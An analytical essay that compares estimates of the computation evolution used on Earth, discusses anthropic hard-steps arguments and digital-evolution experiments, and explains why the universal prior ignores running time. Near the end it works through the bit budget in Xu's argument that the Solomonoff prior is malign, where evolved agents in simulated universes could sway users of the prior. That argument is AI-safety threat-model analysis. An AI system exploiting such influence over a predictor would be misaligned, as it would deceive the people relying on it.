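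Kurian gets a much larger total by counting a process that most biologists wouldn't call computation. Cells contain a skeleton of protein fibers, and the fibers contain tryptophan, a small molecule that absorbs ultraviolet light. When many tryptophans share a single photon, they can release it faster than one would alone, an effect called superradiance. Kurian and his colleagues found signs of superradiance in these fibers at room temperature. From the speed of the emission, he estimates that a bundle of fibers could perform up to 10^13 operations a second, compared with 10^3 for a neuron that signals in the ordinary way.

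He then estimates how many fibers exist. Organisms whose cells have nuclei contain about 465 billion tonnes of carbon, which at a billionth of a gram per cell makes about 5 × 10^26 cells. With 100 fibers per cell and 10^13 operations per fiber per second, these cells could perform about 5 × 10^41 operations a second, which Kurian rounds to 10^41. The evolution anchor is also 10^41, but it counts operations over all of history rather than per second. Assuming the same biomass for the whole age of the Earth, he gives 10^60 operations as the most that these organisms can have performed.

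His factors actually multiply to about 7 × 10^58. The difference matters because he conjectures that life's total equals the age of the universe divided by the Planck time, a tiny unit of time built from the constants of physics. That ratio is 8 × 10^60, more than a hundred times the product of his factors. The square of the ratio is about the number of operations the whole universe could have performed, so he proposes that life's capacity is the square root of the universe's. With gaps this large, the match looks like a coincidence that rounding helped to produce.

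The more serious problem is energy. Each ultraviolet photon carries about 7 × 10^-19 joules. If every operation used one, a fiber bundle at full speed would give off several microwatts, which agrees with the power Kurian quotes for the pulses. All the fibers on Earth would together give off about 3 × 10^23 watts, more than two million times the sunlight the planet absorbs. Kurian calculates that a human brain working this way would have to get rid of about 10^5 watts, whereas a real brain uses about 20. Kurian calls the higher rate sustainable because it would take decades to use up a thousandth of the energy in the brain's mass, but brains get their energy from food, not from their mass.

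Even at lower speeds, there is little reason to count these events as computation. The experiment showed that the fibers emit light collectively, but not that cells use the light to make decisions or store information. Kurian's 10^60 is therefore an upper limit, which the fibers could reach only if each used its fastest process all the time, and that would take more energy than is available. His estimate for ordinary neurons is more useful. Using a different method, based on the mass of animals and their brains, he estimates that all neurons together perform about 10^25 operations a second, the same as Cotra's figure for worms. The agreement is partly luck, because he assumes far fewer neurons than she does and more operations from each.

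### The whole universe

Lloyd counts everything that matter does, whether or not it relates to life. Kurian gives a compact derivation of Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations. The density of the universe is roughly 1/(Gt²), where G is the gravitational constant and t is the universe's age. Light, moving at speed c, has had time to travel a distance ct, so the volume is about (ct)³. Multiplying density by volume gives the mass, and multiplying that by c² gives an energy of c⁵t/G. Multiplying this energy by t and dividing by ħ, the reduced Planck constant, gives c⁵t²/(Għ) operations, which is the square of the universe's age in Planck times. The result is between 10^120 and 10^123, depending on numerical factors that this derivation omits.

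By the same calculation, the Earth's mass of 6 × 10^24 kilograms would allow about 3 × 10^91 operations over Cotra's 10^16 seconds. Nearly all of that, as in Lloyd's total, comes from the energy in the mass of atoms, which ordinary computers and brains can't use.

The table lists the estimates. They use different units (elementary quantum operations, copied bases and FLOPs), so only large differences between them are meaningful. The last column gives each estimate as a power of two so that running time can be compared with program length.

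| Author | Year | What is counted | Result | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 2012 | Activity of neurons, in models of varying detail | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP | 138 to 171 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Activity of nervous systems | 10^41 FLOP | 136 |
| Sempere's examples, totals by Ahuja and Schmidt | 2022, 2023 | A Minecraft-like world; an atmosphere model | 5 × 10^27; 4 × 10^29 FLOP | 92; 98 |
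| meanderingmoose | 2022 | Atoms of living things and their surroundings, one calculation per second each | 10^60 FLOP | 199 |
| Erdil | 2022 | Computation that sunlight could support | 10^45 FLOP | 149 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | 2023 | The same, at the efficiency of human bodies and brains | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP as published; about 10^47 with the missing years | 134 to 135; 156 |
| Landenmark and colleagues | 2015 | DNA bases copied into RNA | 1.6 × 10^39 a second; 10^55 over 10^16 seconds | 130; 183 |
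| Kurian | 2025 | Light emission by protein fibers | 10^60 operations | 199 |
| Lloyd | 2002 | Everything matter in the observable universe could have done | 10^120 operations | 399 |

For a universe like ours, Lloyd's figure is the closest to a universe program's running time, because it is the only one that includes everything the program has to simulate. The molecular estimate is the next closest, but it covers one planet at most and allows far too little computation per atom. The estimates for neurons and sunlight cover only a small part of the computation. For smaller or simpler universes, where the running time could be well below 10^120, the evolution anchor remains the most defensible rough minimum.

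## Whether Earth's history was typical

These estimates all describe Earth, where intelligence did evolve. If intelligence never evolves on most planets like Earth, a rerun of Earth's history would usually not produce it. Producing intelligence would then take many such planets, or much more time on one, so the estimates would understate the computation evolution normally needs.

### What our own existence shows

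Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 such planets. Either way, everyone who asks whether Earth's history was typical lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This bias in what observers can see is called an observation selection effect.

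Unlike most traits, intelligence doesn't become more likely to be easy to evolve just because we find it on Earth. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares it with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find it here, so finding it is evidence that it isn't. Suppose we think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. Finding intelligence has no such effect, because we would have found it here however rarely it evolves. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* makes the same point about the lucky accidents in our past, such as a moon that stabilizes the planet and a giant neighbor that deflects comets. Every intelligent species would find similar accidents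 in its own past.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here the people in the rooms. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% of people after tails, so heads has a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favors hypotheses with more observers, so before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number cancels this, leaving even odds.

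Under the self-sampling assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is hard to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favors Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should bet on easy evolution even if the other evidence favored hard evolution by a factor of a trillion trillion. They add that it makes people certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, if they gave the idea any chance to begin with. Anyone unwilling to settle an empirical question this way has to look at the details of Earth's history.

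### Steps that were unlikely to happen in time

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about half of the available time to evolve on Earth. The Earth is about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total. The biology of evolution and the physics of the Sun have no obvious connection, so Carter thought it implausible that the two timescales just happened to match. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. That leaves the possibility that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On the few planets where it does evolve, it must do so while the star still shines steadily, and it will tend to take much of that time.

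Carter's explanation was that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) compares them to rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

If a step happens at random with a constant rate λ per year, and a planet stays habitable for T years, the chance that the step happens in time is about λT when λT is much smaller than 1. For n such steps that must happen in order, the chance of finishing by time t is about λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ/n!. Among planets that finish within T, the share that had finished by time t is this chance divided by its value at t = T. The rates cancel, leaving (t/T)ⁿ. On these planets, step r happens on average at rT/(n+1), so the last step happens on average at nT/(n+1).

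The rates do not affect the average spacing of the steps because a rare event, if it happens within a window, is equally likely to happen at any moment in it. The n steps fall like n random points on a line, which on average divide it into n+1 equal parts.

If a planet stays habitable for 6 billion years and intelligence requires three hard steps, with expected waits of 60 billion, 600 billion and 6 trillion years, the chances of each step happening in time are about 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of all three happening in the right order is the product of these, divided by 6 because only one of the six possible orders is right, or about one in six million. On the planets that succeed, the steps happen on average after 1.5, 3 and 4.5 billion years. If the third step had an expected wait of 6 quadrillion years instead, a thousand times fewer planets would succeed, but the average dates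 would be the same.

We can therefore use the dates to estimate the number of hard steps, n, but not their difficulty. On average, the time left after the last step equals the gap between steps, so n is roughly the time used divided by the time remaining. Carter originally inferred one or two hard steps from 5 billion years used and 5 billion remaining. He raised the number to between four and eight after climate research suggested that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Estimates of the remaining time now range from 1 to 1.9 billion years, which would imply two to five steps.

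A very large number of hard steps is difficult to reconcile with how much habitable time Earth has left. If Earth has used four-fifths of its habitable period, then among planets that complete n hard steps in time, the share that finish this early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps, the figure Shulman and Bostrom quote from the economist Robin Hanson, but about 1% for twenty and 2 × 10^-10 for a hundred. Intelligence could still be rare if there were few hard steps, because a single step can be arbitrarily improbable, as *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out.

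### Animals that became clever separately

The selection effect guarantees only that human intelligence evolved once, so cases of similar intelligence evolving in other branches of the tree of life are better evidence of what evolution can do easily.

Shulman and Bostrom give three examples of animals that evolved intelligence separately from humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The lines that led to crows and to humans separated about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognize themselves in a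 mirror.

These cases make it unlikely that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's takes extraordinary luck. Shulman lists three remaining explanations for human intelligence. It may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans. Or the wormlike ancestor may already have had an unusually extensible brain, in which case the luck came earlier and every clever animal inherited that brain's basic design.

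Eyes show how a shared inheritance could mislead us. They evolved separately many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Nervous systems may have appeared only once. Treating an octopus as a halfway point to a human is also risky, because its brain may work in a way that can't be extended. Similarly, chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can turn one into a general intelligence by enlarging it.

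The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following, so a civilization could be alone on its planet even if intelligence evolves easily. Humans are now the dominant tool users, and every other hominin is extinct. So the fact that only humans reached this level is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is hard to evolve.

### Improbable steps or a slow planet

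*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the expected waiting times for several transitions, including the origins of life, complex cells and intelligence. It starts with a prior that spreads probability over a wide range of waiting times, then updates on when each transition happened. It finds that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

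The second half of that result depends heavily on the prior. Once a step's expected wait is much longer than the habitable period, an even longer wait doesn't change the dates that survivors observe. The data can provide evidence against short waits, but we can't use them to tell a wait of 100 billion years from one of 100 trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues said that reaching the opposite conclusion would require very conservative priors, much earlier or repeated transitions, or another reason why the transitions took so long.

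Carter wrote that it was hard to think of anything that would have delayed our arrival. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that Earth's environment did. Judging by the highest settlements where people live permanently, humans need air with at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere didn't reliably contain that much until 420 to 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived here for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. Animals and complex cells needed oxygen too, and before about 2.4 billion years ago the air had almost none. Evolution may have been quick whenever conditions allowed it, with the delays due to the time the environment took to change.

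They also question whether the candidate steps were improbable. The main reason to think they were is that each seems to have happened only once, but other occurrences may have left no trace. The ancestor of algae and plants gained its ability to photosynthesize by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long considered this event unique, until they realized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

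A successful group of organisms can also stop others from repeating its success. The first bacteria to produce oxygen may have outcompeted any rivals that were still evolving this ability, and the oxygen that built up in the air would have prevented life from starting again.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the planet's changes to have been likely, and they give some grounds for thinking so. In several models, once photosynthesis has begun, oxygen rises to modern levels without further unlikely events. If the rise was unlikely, it would be a hard step in geology instead of biology. Carter had already suggested in 2007 that the rise of oxygen in the air was a hard step, or the direct result of one.

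The gaps between the five candidate steps that Mills and colleagues examine (life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans) average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. If the steps were scattered randomly, as the model assumes, the gaps should vary by nearly as much as their average length. The record is, if anything, more regular than the model predicts, although proponents have treated the even spacing as a success for the model.

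If Mills and colleagues are right, most planets that start out like Earth would produce something like us given enough time, and the total computation evolution used on Earth is a fair guide to what such planets need. If Earth is instead a rare success, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue, its total leaves out the computation on similar planets where nothing like us evolved.

### Correcting the total for luck

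Erdil raised this problem for the evolution anchor in *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. If the amount of computation used on Earth produces intelligence with probability p, one might have to multiply the estimate by 1/p, and nobody knows how small p is. The AI researcher John Schulman replied that running one search for much longer is far more useful than running many independent searches and keeping the best result. The correction would therefore be much smaller if the extra computation went into one long search.

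Erdil estimated the size of this effect using Hanson and his colleagues' model from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Their estimates suggest that about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilization that spreads through space within 10 billion years. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as time to the power n. With about ten hard steps, 100 times as much time raises the chance by a factor of 100^10, or 10^20, which gives roughly even odds of success. The correction is therefore only about two orders of magnitude. For n steps it is about 20/n orders, which is about three for six steps and twenty for one.

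Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the correction at zero to six orders of magnitude, which would put the evolution anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. They take Hanson's estimate to be about six hard steps (with a range of 3 to 12), rather than Erdil's ten. Erdil's formula gives 6.7 orders of magnitude for three steps, close to their upper estimate of six.

The lower end rests on the idea that everything that matters for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years. If hard steps are hundreds of millions of years apart, this period was probably too short to contain one. Any luck would then have come earlier, and the estimate of the computation done in this period needs no correction for it. In a comment on *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil adds that a hard step from apes to humans would imply around 100 hard steps in total, which doesn't fit the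 rest of the record. With six hard steps in 4.5 billion years, the chance that the last one took 10 million years or less is only about 1%.

This counts against a hard step that became possible only once there were apes, but not against one that had been possible since the first animals and happened to succeed recently, which is close to how Carter interprets the last of his six hard steps. The intelligence of octopuses and crows narrows the possibilities further, since such a step would have to go beyond the abilities they reached.

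The correction could exceed six orders of magnitude, because Erdil's formula assumes that all the hard steps are equally hard. If two steps have a combined chance of 10^-20 per habitable period and each has a chance of 10^-10, a planet would need about 10^10 habitable periods to complete both. If one has a chance of 1/10 and the other 10^-19, it would need about 10^19. Equal steps give the shortest total wait for a given combined chance, so for a given number of steps, Erdil's figure is the smallest correction the model allows. We can't infer from the dates of the steps on successful planets whether they were equally hard. Some requirements, such as the planet's starting composition, may also have only one chance of being met, so extra time wouldn't help.

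A real planet can't run for 10^10 habitable periods, so the more natural correction for a universe is to count planets. If one in 10^20 produces intelligence, the expected number needed for one success is 10^20. If each did as much neural computation as Earth, the total would rise from the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP to 10^61. But a planet that never gets past bacteria has no neurons and adds nothing to the total, so the correction depends on the chance of getting from neurons to intelligence. The table shows three ways of dividing the same overall chance between the steps before and after neurons.

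| Where the luck was needed | Chance of reaching neurons | Chance from neurons to intelligence | Planets with neurons per success | Neural computation per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All before neurons | 10^-20 | about 1 | about 1 | 10^41 FLOP |
| Evenly divided | 10^-10 | 10^-10 | 10^10 | 10^51 FLOP |
| All after neurons | about 1 | 10^-20 | 10^20 | 10^61 FLOP |

The evidence from clever animals favors the top of the table, but not decisively. Shulman and Bostrom describe a kind of failure that the dates couldn't reveal. Perhaps nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear usually can't be extended and occupies every niche in which a better kind might have started. Animals on such a planet would do as much neural computation as those on Earth without ever evolving intelligence, while the successful planets would show the usual sequence of dates.

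Whether Earth's history was typical makes little difference to a program that simulates a whole universe, because the program runs every planet anyway and only one of them has to produce intelligence. The three rows of the table differ in how much of the computation happens in neurons, which is a tiny part of the total. Erdil's figures put 10^20 planets in a region a billion light-years on a side, which is far smaller than the observable universe. Lloyd's estimate of 10^120 operations for our universe therefore already includes the planets where intelligence never evolved.

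Planets where intelligence failed to evolve would add to the running time only if intelligence were so rare that a universe like ours would probably contain none. If it evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, the program would have to simulate a universe vastly larger than the part we can see. The extra steps would not reduce the program's weight in the universal prior, but the program would have to specify a universe that large, and its output rule might need more bits to pick out one planet among so many.

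### Evolution run on computers

Earth's record can't show how evolution would go in a universe with different laws, such as the rules of the Game of Life. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which computer programs reproduce, mutate and compete.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space and processing time. They started each of 50 populations with 3,600 copies of a program that could only reproduce. Programs that evolved to perform any of nine logic operations ran faster, with larger rewards for more complicated operations. The hardest operation compares two numbers and reports which of their bits match. Each population ran for 100,000 rounds, with about 30 instructions per program per round, or roughly 10^10 instructions per population.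 By the end, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved the hardest operation. When the experimenters rewarded only that operation in another 50 populations, none of the populations evolved it.

With the same amount of computation, the evolving programs reached the last stage about half the time when every stage was useful to them, and never when only the last one was. This supports the worry about environments that reward the wrong things. Nobody designed the rewards on Earth, and we don't know how often a planet happens to have a suitable series of them.

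The Avida programs could copy themselves from the start. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether self-copying would arise on its own. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, they joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite its own text, and then separated the strings. Within 16,000 rounds, programs that copied themselves had emerged and spread in 40% of the runs. Each pair could run for at most about 8,000 steps, so 16,000 rounds took at most about 10^13 steps.

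That is 28 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor, and it produced something that corresponds loosely to the origin of life. The result suggests that self-replication needn't be a hard step in every universe. It doesn't show that life started easily on Earth, because the programming language already had instructions for copying a byte, whereas chemistry had to arrive at its own means of copying. The choice of language also mattered. In another simple language, the experimenters could write a self-replicating program by hand, but none emerged by itself.

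Neither experiment can be scaled up into an estimate of the computation needed to evolve intelligence. The programs that evolved were short and didn't learn while they ran, and we can't infer from the computation used to evolve them how much the next transition would need, let alone how many transitions remain. Extrapolating from 10^13 steps requires assuming that the later stages are about as easy as the first. The researchers also chose the languages, the rewards and the program sizes, so the experiments involved selection of their own.

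## Why the universal prior contains no term for running time

A universe program has the same weight in the universal prior whichever estimate of evolution's computation is right, because the formula for that weight does not include the number of steps the program runs.

### The formula

The universal prior gives a string of data x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^−l(p), summed over every program p for which U(p) = x*

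Here U is the chosen universal machine, and U(p) is what it prints when it runs the program p. The asterisk stands for any continuation, so U(p) = x* means that the output begins with x. The length of p in bits is l(p), and Σ means that we add up the terms. The sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer print x if we cut bits off the end. Otherwise we would count the same program many times, with different useless bits attached.

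A program is included in the sum for M(x) if its output begins with x, no matter how long that output takes to appear or whether the program ever halts. Suppose two 100-bit programs both print x, one after 10^3 steps and the other after 10^41. Each adds 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31, to M(x).

### Where the weights come from

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the formula from an assumption of ignorance. Suppose some program of at most L bits produces the data, and we know nothing else about it. We then have no reason to prefer one string of L bits to another, so each of the 2^L strings gets the probability 2^−L. We can pad a program of l bits to length L by adding L − l bits that don't affect what it does, and there are 2^(L−l) ways to do this. Together, the padded versions have the probability 2^(L−l) × 2^−L = 2^−l. This doesn't depend on L, so we can make L as large as we like.

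If L is 10, for example, there are 1,024 strings, of which eight begin with a given 7-bit program and two begin with a given 9-bit program. The preference for short programs comes entirely from this counting.

The universal prior also depends on the probability that a given program prints x. Programs are deterministic, so this probability is 1 if the program's output begins with x and 0 otherwise. It is 1 whether the program prints x immediately or after 10^41 steps.

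The rules of probability require the weights of all programs to add up to no more than 1. At most a thousand programs can therefore have a weight of a thousandth or more, and any prior over infinitely many programs must eventually give long ones very little weight. Many priors meet this requirement, including some that also lower a program's weight for each step it runs, so the case for leaving out running time rests on what the universal prior can guarantee without it.

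### What the prior guarantees

Some hypotheses, such as that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, assign probabilities to data instead of predicting them exactly. Let v be any such hypothesis that a program can compute, v(x) the probability it gives to the data x, and K(v) its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that, apart from a constant factor, M(x) is also the sum of 2^−K(v) × v(x) over all these hypotheses. The two forms agree because any random process is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic processes.

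None of the terms in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(v) × v(x)

This property, called dominance, means that M always gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that v gives them, however much data we collect. The fraction depends on how many bits it takes to describe v, not on how long v takes to compute.

Dominance limits the total error in M's predictions. Suppose the shortest program that produces the data is K bits long. Before each symbol appears, M gives some probability to symbols other than the correct one. Rathmanner and Hutter show that these probabilities sum to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K, over an infinite sequence.

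To prove this, let q be the probability M gave to a symbol just before it appeared. The product of the q's for the first n symbols is at least the probability M gives the whole string, and by dominance that probability is at least 2^−K for every n. So the sum of −ln q is at most K ln 2. Since 1 − q is never larger than −ln q, the sum of the errors is also at most K ln 2.

For a 100-bit program, the total error is at most 69.3. M can therefore give the wrong symbols a probability of one half or more at most 138 times in total, whether the program takes 10^3 steps or 10^41. For a universe program of 1,000 bytes, the top of Xu's range, the total error is at most about 5,500. Ray Solomonoff proved a similar result for random processes in 1978. The expected sum of the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones is less than K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is now the complexity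 of the true process.

If the prior also lowered a program's weight for each step it ran, slow programs would start with less weight, and the error bound would be looser when the true process was slow to compute. Because the prior ignores running time, the same bound covers every computable process, and its tightness depends only on the process's complexity.

### The price is that nobody can compute it

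Running time affects our approximations of M(x), though not M(x) itself. We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in turns, giving each of them more and more steps, and adding a program's weight to a total once its output begins with x. The total rises toward M(x) and never passes it, but we can't tell how close it is. In the example with two 100-bit programs, the total doesn't include the slow program's 2^-100 until that program has run for 10^41 steps. Until then, we may have no way to distinguish it from a program that will never print anything. The prediction for the next symbol is even harder to approximate, because our estimate of it is one such total divided by another and can move up or down as slow programs finish.

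No predictor that a computer can run has M's guarantee, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by calculating its probabilities for each next digit and writing down the less probable one. A computer can produce this sequence because it can run the predictor. The predictor never gives the actual digit a probability above one half, so its total error after n digits is at least n/2, which grows without limit. M's total error on the same sequence stays below 0.69 times the length of a program that contains the predictor and a few extra instructions.

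A predictor that considers only programs that print each digit within some fixed number of steps can itself be run on a computer, given enough time. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can therefore produce a sequence that the predictor never learns. That program must exceed the step limit, or the predictor would have included it and eventually learned the sequence. To learn every computable sequence, a predictor has to include programs of every running time.

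### How long short programs can run

The Busy Beaver records show how long a short program can run before halting. BB(n) is the number of steps taken by the longest-running n-state machine that halts. Its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record holder, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, but for decades nobody knew whether another five-state machine ran longer before halting.

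Blanchard and colleagues proved that none does by working out, for every five-state machine, whether it halts. They first removed redundant machines, leaving 181,385,789 to check. They identified the ones that halt by simulating them, and handled nearly all the others with algorithms called deciders. A typical decider describes a set of situations that includes every one the machine can reach, then checks that no step leads out of the set and that the machine doesn't halt in any of them. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. Coq, a program that verifies proofs step by step, checked the whole argument. In July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean, another such program.

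Nobody knows BB(6), but the record running time is far beyond any estimate of evolution's computation. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a six-state machine from July 2000 that runs for more than 5 × 10^42 steps, and another from August 2000 that runs for more than 6 × 10^119, close to Lloyd's figure for the universe. These comparisons are loose, because a step of a Turing machine does much less than a FLOP. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a machine that runs for more steps than a tower of ten million 10s, each the exponent of the one below. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), the tower would stretch for about 25 miles in ordinary type. Nine days later, mxdys found the current record holder, which runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps.

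The evolution anchor is negligible next to such numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrated this by saying that if you had as many grains of sand as the earlier of the two June records, they would fill about that many copies of the observable universe. Dividing the record by the number of grains that fit in one universe therefore barely changes it, on any scale suited to numbers this large, and dividing it by the anchor's 10^41 changes it even less.

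In a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Shawn Ligocki, who has held the six-state record, explained how such small machines run for so long. Each machine repeatedly turns a number into a larger one, and halts only when dividing the result by a small number leaves a particular remainder. In each round, the five-state champion multiplies, a six-state machine from 2022 raises a number to a power, and the current six-state champion builds a tower of powers. Nested loops are enough for this, since repeated addition is multiplication and repeated multiplication gives powers.

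A very long running time does indirectly require a longer program, because a machine that halts after more than BB(n) steps must have more than n states. But a running time of 10^41 steps requires only a very short program, because a six-state machine, which can be described in 56 bits, can run for longer than that before halting.

These machines also show how soon the impossibility of computing M becomes a practical obstacle. In autumn 2026, around a thousand six-state machines were still unclassified. One of them, Antihydra, almost certainly runs forever, but proving it appears to be about as hard as proving the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in number theory. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. If a program prints its result only when such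 a machine halts, we can't know whether the program's weight belongs in the sum without settling the conjecture.

A long running time doesn't mean that anything evolves. One of the thirteen difficult five-state machines, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps and then repeats the same pattern forever. That number of steps exceeds Shulman and Bostrom's highest total for the FLOP performed by all nervous systems. The two machines that mxdys found repeatedly add 1 to a binary number until it needs another digit, then start a new phase. Evolution needs things that copy themselves with variations and compete, and a counter has none. Because the universal prior doesn't penalize running time, a universe program can run for as long as evolution needs, but it still needs bits to specify laws and a starting state in which evolution can happen.

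### What it costs to say when

A universe program doesn't have to specify how long it will run, because its loop keeps running. Its output rule, however, must specify where and when to start reading, and specifying the time can require bits.

Suppose the program simulates the Game of Life, and each update of one cell counts as one step. The rule needs a number of about 136 bits to pick out an arbitrary update among 10^41, since 2^136 is roughly 10^41. That number specifies both the cell and the time, and it lowers the program's weight by a factor of about 10^41, as if the weight were divided equally among all the updates.

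A moment with a short description takes far fewer bits to specify. In a notation with ten digits and a sign for powers, each symbol takes about 3.5 bits, so 10^41 itself takes about 17 bits. So does 9^9^9, which has about 370 million digits. The table compares some of these bit counts, leaving out the few extra bits a program needs to interpret the notation and to mark where a number ends.

| What the rule specifies | Approximate cost in bits |
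|---|---|
| An arbitrary second since the Big Bang | 59 |
| An arbitrary update among 10^41 | 136 |
| An arbitrary update among 10^120 | 399 |
| The number 10^41 | 17 |
| The number 9^9^9 | 17 |
| The running time of the six-state record holder | 56 |
| The running time of a 13-state machine that exceeds Graham's number | 149 |

Graham's number, which comes from a proof in combinatorics, is vastly larger than the six-state record. According to BusyBeaverWiki, an enthusiast found the 13-state machine that exceeds Graham's number in March 2026. Specifying that machine takes only 13 more bits than picking out an arbitrary update among 10^41.

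Few moments have short descriptions, though. There are fewer than 2^126 programs shorter than 126 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^136 possible numbers can have a description that saves more than ten bits. An output rule can start reading extremely late with almost no increase in its length, but only if it starts at one of the few moments with a short description.

Xu's estimate for a Game of Life universe depends on the prior having no term for running time. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, he guesses that about 16 bytes could specify a universe that gives rise to goal-directed beings. He allows roughly 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for the starting pattern and 2 for an output rule that reads one cell at some large, easily described interval, then rounds the total up from 14. A 16-byte program has a weight of 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39.

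Each part of the budget is a guess, and each is probably low. For the rules, Xu found programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. He used the shortest, which a friend who enjoys writing very short programs thought contained only about 4 bytes of information. Xu chose the most favorable language because evolved agents would concentrate on users of the prior whose universal machine makes the agents' own universe short to describe. With the 96-byte program, the budget would be 106 bytes.

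The 8 bytes for the starting pattern allow 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, different squares. The guess is right only if at least one of them leads to intelligent life. A program could instead fill a huge grid with random-looking cells by calculating the digits of a number such as pi. This would take more bytes but would give evolution far more patterns to start from.

The 2 bytes for the output rule allow only 65,536 rules, enough to cover only places and times with very short descriptions. If the rule had to specify an arbitrary update among 10^41, it would need 17 bytes, and the whole program would need 29. That is still near the bottom of Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, but the 15 extra bytes reduce the program's weight by a factor of 2^120, or about 10^36. How much this matters depends on the rival programs, which also have to specify when to start reading, as Xu notes, crediting Christiano.

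### Whether running time should count

Nobody disputes that the formula ignores running time. People disagree about whether a prior should.

One view is that a prior should describe what is likely to be true, and that a law of nature is no less likely to be true because simulating it takes many steps. For example, an ordinary computer probably needs vastly more steps to simulate quantum mechanics than to simulate nineteenth-century physics, yet experiments support quantum mechanics. A penalty for each step would count against quantum mechanics for a reason unrelated to the evidence. The size of the penalty would also depend heavily on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but it can change running times by a factor that grows with the length of the computation.

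Rathmanner and Hutter take this view when they treat universal induction as a gold standard that practical methods should approximate. Their derivation assumes that some program produces the data, and it places no limit on the resources available to run that program. Anyone who thinks our universe runs on somebody's computer with limited resources might reasonably reject the assumption that there is no limit.

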